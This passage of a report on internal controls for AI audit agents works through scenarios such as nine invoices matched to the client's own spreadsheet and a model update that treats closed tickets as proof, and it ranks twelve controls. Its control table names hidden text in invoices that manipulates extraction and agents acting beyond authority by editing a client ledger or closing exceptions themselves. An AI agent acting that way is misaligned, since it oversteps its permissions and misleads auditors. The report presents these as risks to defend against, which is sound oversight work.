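Certification also changes the plan. Agents failed nearly all their attempts at receivables workpapers in tests by Huang and colleagues, so the firm can't reasonably certify its agent to complete one. It certifies the agent only to look for a deposit and a shipment for each invoice a person has selected, and to propose a result. A senior writes the conclusion. The firm tests the second agent on last year's access reviews, whose answers people have rechecked.

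In *Internal Controls Over Generative AI*, Chaudhry and Saxena (2026) examine controls by inventing a failure for each of COSO's capability types and working out which control should have stopped it. In one scenario, a tool that reads scanned faxes produces a fictitious $47,000 freight charge. The amount is too small to trigger a review, so the company posts it and finds the mistake six weeks later. They trace the mistake to a risk assessment that ignored poor scans, a badly set confidence threshold, and a failure to track accuracy by type of document. The two examples below instead start with an error and follow it forward to the control that stops it.

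### Nine invoices and the wrong document

The senior selects 60 invoices. For each one, the approved plan requires a deposit on a statement that came directly from the bank. The manufacturer has two bank accounts, and the January statement for the second one is late. Nine of the 60 customers paid into that account.

The agent finds 51 deposits on the first statement and none for the other nine invoices, so it keeps looking. The client's folder contains a spreadsheet of cash received since the year-end, which lists all nine customers with the right amounts. The agent marks the nine invoices as matched.

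Most of the controls don't flag this mistake, because the spreadsheet belongs to this engagement, the agent is allowed to read it, it contains no hidden instructions, and the agent is running the certified version. Certification included cases with missing files, which made the mistake less likely but couldn't rule it out.

The evidence rule stops the error. Every file has a label showing its source, and for this test the software accepts only files from the bank, so it rejects the nine results. The agent can record only "could not perform" for those invoices, and the draft shows 51 matched and nine open.

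The open items go to the senior, who asks the bank for the second statement. It shows eight of the nine deposits. The ninth invoice, for $64,000, has no deposit on either statement, even though the client's spreadsheet lists a payment. Someone may have recorded a payment against the wrong customer by mistake, or invented the receipt to hide an invented sale. The senior can now investigate a discrepancy that the agent's first draft would have hidden.

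Suppose instead that a junior had saved the client's spreadsheet in the folder for bank documents. The label would be wrong, and the rule would accept all nine matches. The next chance to catch the error would be the re-performed sample, in which a person looks for the deposits on the named bank statements. The sample is more likely to catch the agent's mistake if the agent made it often.

| Invoices redone, out of 60 | Chance of including at least one of nine bad matches | Chance of including a single bad match |
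|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 17% |
| 25 | 99.5% | 42% |

Re-performance is therefore a strong second defence against a mistake the agent repeats, but it will probably miss one the agent makes only once. If an invoice is large enough that a wrong match could be material, the team should have a person test it, whether or not it is in the random sample.

### A closed ticket and an open account

In April the manufacturer's head of accounting marked 14 user accounts for removal, including one that belonged to an accountant who had left. The IT department closed all 14 tickets but did not remove one of the accounts. The audit team tests this access review in August.

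The error starts in July, when the vendor replaces the model behind the access-review agent. The old version looked up every removed account in the current user list. The new version treats a closed ticket as proof that the account is closed. It would pass all 14 removals, and the workpaper would link to 14 genuine tickets.

Requiring a fixed model version prevents this error before the test begins. The gateway compares the agent's model with the certified one and blocks the job because they differ. The certification team then runs its test cases on the new model, which fails a case with a closed ticket and an account that is still open.

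The vendor has already withdrawn the old model, so the team uses its manual fallback. A junior checks the 14 accounts against the user list, which takes less than an hour, and finds the departed accountant's account. The manager then decides how serious the deficiency is.

The gateway can compare only version names, so it would miss a change if a vendor updated the model and kept the name. COSO warns that models and settings can change without visible notice. The team should therefore run a few test cases at the start of each testing period, even if nothing seems to have changed. With only 14 removals, the team could also have a person retest all of them every time. The agent would then save very little work, which is a reason to use it only on larger user lists.

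### Removing one control at a time

Every control in a minimum set should cover some risk that the others don't. For each of the twelve controls, the next table describes a failure that the other eleven could miss.

| Control removed | What could happen | Risk left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner and inventory | Nobody notices that the auditor's agent and the client's agent share a model | Loss of independence |
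| Certification by use | The manual lets client documents replace bank evidence, and every team follows it | Non-compliant method |
| Access limited to the engagement | A permitted search returns a competitor's price list | Disclosure of client data |
| Permitted-action list | The agent corrects a customer code in the client's ledger | Action outside authority |
| Untrusted-input handling | Hidden text in an invoice changes the amount that the agent extracts | Manipulated input |
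| Evidence rules with source links | Nine invoices match the client's own spreadsheet | Weak evidence |
| "Could not perform" result | The template allows only "matched" or "exception", so untested items get a false answer | Incomplete work |
| Approval gates | The agent decides that an account left open for months is harmless and closes the exception | Action outside authority |
| Re-performance of a sample | The agent misreads every credit note in the same way, and reviewers approve its tidy explanations | Over-reliance by people |
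| Retained log | An inspector asks what the agent searched, and only the agent's own summary survives | Missing documentation |
| Fixed versions with retesting | A new model accepts closed tickets as proof | Uncontrolled change |
| Stop and manual fallback | The agent fails in the last week, and the team signs a half-finished test | Incomplete work |

Removing some of these controls would do more damage than removing others. Without the evidence rule, the nine bad matches would probably have reached the final workpaper unless the sample caught them. A manual fallback matters less if failures are rare, and Huang and colleagues had to rerun less than 1% of their attempts because of outside errors, such as a failed connection to the model. But a firm that runs hundreds of jobs in February should expect a few such failures, and a withdrawn model can stop all the jobs at once.

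The test shows that each control does something the others don't, but not that twelve is the right number, because the count depends on how a firm groups the controls. For instance, a firm could make the "could not perform" result part of the evidence rules, and it would then have eleven controls and the same protection.

Shorter lists leave gaps. RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* names documented risk assessments, monitored metrics and logged evidence of human review and usage as the minimum. An audit team could have had all of these and still accepted the nine bad matches, because none of them defines good evidence. Fulmore's five written controls are an inventory, evidence that an auditor can replay, sign-off scaled to risk, a close reading of the vendor's assurance reports, and monitoring with a point at which the company withdraws the agent. Their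 records would have let a reviewer find the spreadsheet, but none of the controls would have rejected it. Fulmore wrote them for a company's monthly close, where the company's own cash records are a normal source, so the omission is more serious for an auditor than for the company.

The twelve controls also have gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the person who configures the agent and the person who writes the checking program may make the same mistake in the specification. If both believe that a deposit from any company in the customer's group settles the invoice, the agent and the program will agree on the wrong answer. The controls cannot detect a fraud in which the bank deposit is genuine but the manufacturer secretly supplied the money, so an auditor has to suspect it and look for it.

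### Drafting, testing and acting

An agent that only writes drafts needs much less than the full set. The table shows the controls that change most with the agent's freedom to act.

| Control | Drafts only | Performs tests | Acts in systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A short trial on old documents | Cases with known answers, some with evidence missing | Also trial runs in a copy of the system |
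| Access | Files that a person supplies | Read-only, for one engagement | A separate, expiring credential for each system |
| Permitted actions | Write a draft | Also search, calculate and fill in draft workpapers | Each action by name, with a cap on number and value |
| Approval gates | The user reads the whole draft | Plan, exceptions and sign-off | Also before any action that is hard to undo |
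| Re-performance | Unnecessary if the user also reads the sources | A random sample, or every item in a small population | Also trace some actions from start to finish |
| Log | Prompt, sources and final draft | Every file, tool call and result | Also regular hashes held by an outsider |
| Fallback | Write it by hand | A tested manual procedure | Also a way to reverse actions already taken |

The other five controls stay much the same. Even a drafting agent needs an owner, a known version, sources that a reader can open, and a way to report that the files don't contain what the user asked for. It also needs protection from hidden text in PDFs, which can distort a summary as easily as a test.

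One setting can move an agent from the first column to the last. In KPMG's email example, the agent is only drafting as long as a person sends the message. If the agent sends it, the agent is acting in a system, and the firm needs to control who receives the message and what the agent attaches. A vendor may present automatic sending as a convenience option, so the inventory should record how the firm has set it.

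The caps in the last column matter because an agent can repeat a small fault quickly. In another scenario by Chaudhry and Saxena, an agent uses last month's exchange rates to post 2,300 entries between companies in the same group over three days. One company's accounts are $12 million too high and another's are too low by the same amount. The group's totals still agree, so nobody notices until the companies prepare their separate accounts. If the agent had needed approval after the first 100 entries, a person comparing a few rates with the current ones would have found the fault on the first day. An audit agent that asks 400 customers to confirm the wrong balance would cause a similar problem, and the firm couldn't take back the letters.

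Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a demanding test for an agent that works across several systems, in which someone picks a transaction at random and asks the company to reconstruct it through every system involved, from its start to its final record. They also ask whether the company includes the software that coordinates the agents in the scope of its IT general controls and its SOX assessment. If it doesn't, the company could test every system the agents use without testing the software that coordinates them.

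When an external auditor's agent "acts in systems", it sends requests, extracts data and updates the firm's own files. It should never post to the client's ledger.

### Where the approaches would disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether a second agent could replace the person who redoes the sample. The FRC thinks even the same model can provide "meaningful review" if given a different prompt with different priorities. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give that arrangement their lowest grade for independence. They cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones, though those judges rated text rather than performing audits.

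In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agent review raised the average quality of the workpapers, but many still had faults. The control set therefore makes review by a second agent optional and requires a person to review the sample. A firm could reasonably use a fixed-rule program instead when the test is a simple comparison, as long as the program gets its data separately from the agent.

The FRC also suggests that a tool's output could include its chain of thought, so that auditors understand the result and don't misuse it. Under the controls in the table, that text doesn't count as proof, but a reviewer can use it as a guide to the sources.

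A firm that follows the FRC might object to any required entries in the control set. For its tool that summarises board minutes, for example, re-performing a sample would add nothing because the auditor reads the minutes anyway. The autonomy table resolves that objection for drafting tools. For agents that perform tests, the set specifies which controls are required but leaves most quantities, including the number of test cases and the sample size, to judgement. A firm with strong test results could re-perform 25 items where another re-performs 60, but it couldn't skip re-performance entirely.

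The access entry lets the agent read nearly everything in one engagement, including sensitive data. Security specialists would object to this, but narrower access would cause other errors, because agents already tend to stop searching too early.

The approaches also differ on where to keep the records. In the FRC's contract example, the audit file shows that the team used the tool, why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected and why, and what testing followed. The firm keeps the rest centrally. That works for test results that apply to every engagement, but a client's audit file should contain at least the run number for the log of that client's run.

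### What a small firm has to do itself

If a three-partner firm buys an agent for receivables testing, the vendor can build the separation between engagements, limits on the agent's actions, document screening, source links, the log and version control. The firm still has to choose an owner, decide what counts as evidence, approve exceptions, redo the sample and know how to finish the testing by hand. It also has to check that the vendor's controls work.

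A SOC report may not help much with that check. Fulmore noted in August 2026 that the AICPA had not yet published guidance on AI in SOC reporting, so a report may contain little information about how a model behaves, when the vendor retrains it or who controls the prompts. Fulmore advises customers to cover such gaps with contract terms, their own controls and their own tests, and to document which of these covers each gap. At a minimum, this firm's contract should provide advance notice of model changes, a period in which the firm can stay on the old version, and a log export that it can keep for seven years.

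The firm should test the tool on its own difficult files. An article in CPA Practice Advisor, by the head of a company that sells AI for SOX testing, recommends bringing the firm's messiest evidence to the vendor's demonstration and refusing the vendor's samples. It reports that about one in five evidence requests to clients comes back wrong the first time, so a tool that works only on clean files will often fail in practice. It also advises recording the hours, rework and follow-up requests under the old method before the pilot starts. Without those figures, the firm would have to rely on the vendor's estimate of the time saved. Fulmore treats claims such as a 90% match rate as marketing until the customer's own data reproduce them.

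A small firm can't test enough cases to prove that an agent is reliable. If it tests the agent on 20 old invoices and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Firms that use the same product could share invented test cases, which contain no client data, and each could add a few in its own format. Until it has better evidence, the firm should use the agent only for drafts and for finding documents, or have a person redo far more than a small sample of the agent's work.

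The controls also take up a larger share of a small team's time, because the hours needed to set them up and maintain them are fixed. The same article cites a KPMG survey in which the average SOX programme took more than 15,000 hours a year, about 40% of them on testing. If the twelve controls take 200 hours to set up and maintain, that is about 3% of the 6,000 testing hours in an average programme, but a third of the testing hours for a team that spends 600. The agent may not save the smaller team enough time to make up for the hours spent on its controls. Such a team may do better with a script for the user lists and a person for everything else.

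If the firm goes ahead, it can record the arrangements on one page. Fulmore suggests a dated memo that the controller signs and the company gives to its auditors before they ask. The audit firm's memo could name the owner, the agent's certified use and version, the evidence rule, the people at each gate, the sample size and the person who can stop the agent. It should also state the error rate at which the firm will stop using the agent. The partners should agree on that rate before the busy season, when a late engagement would give them a reason to tolerate more errors.
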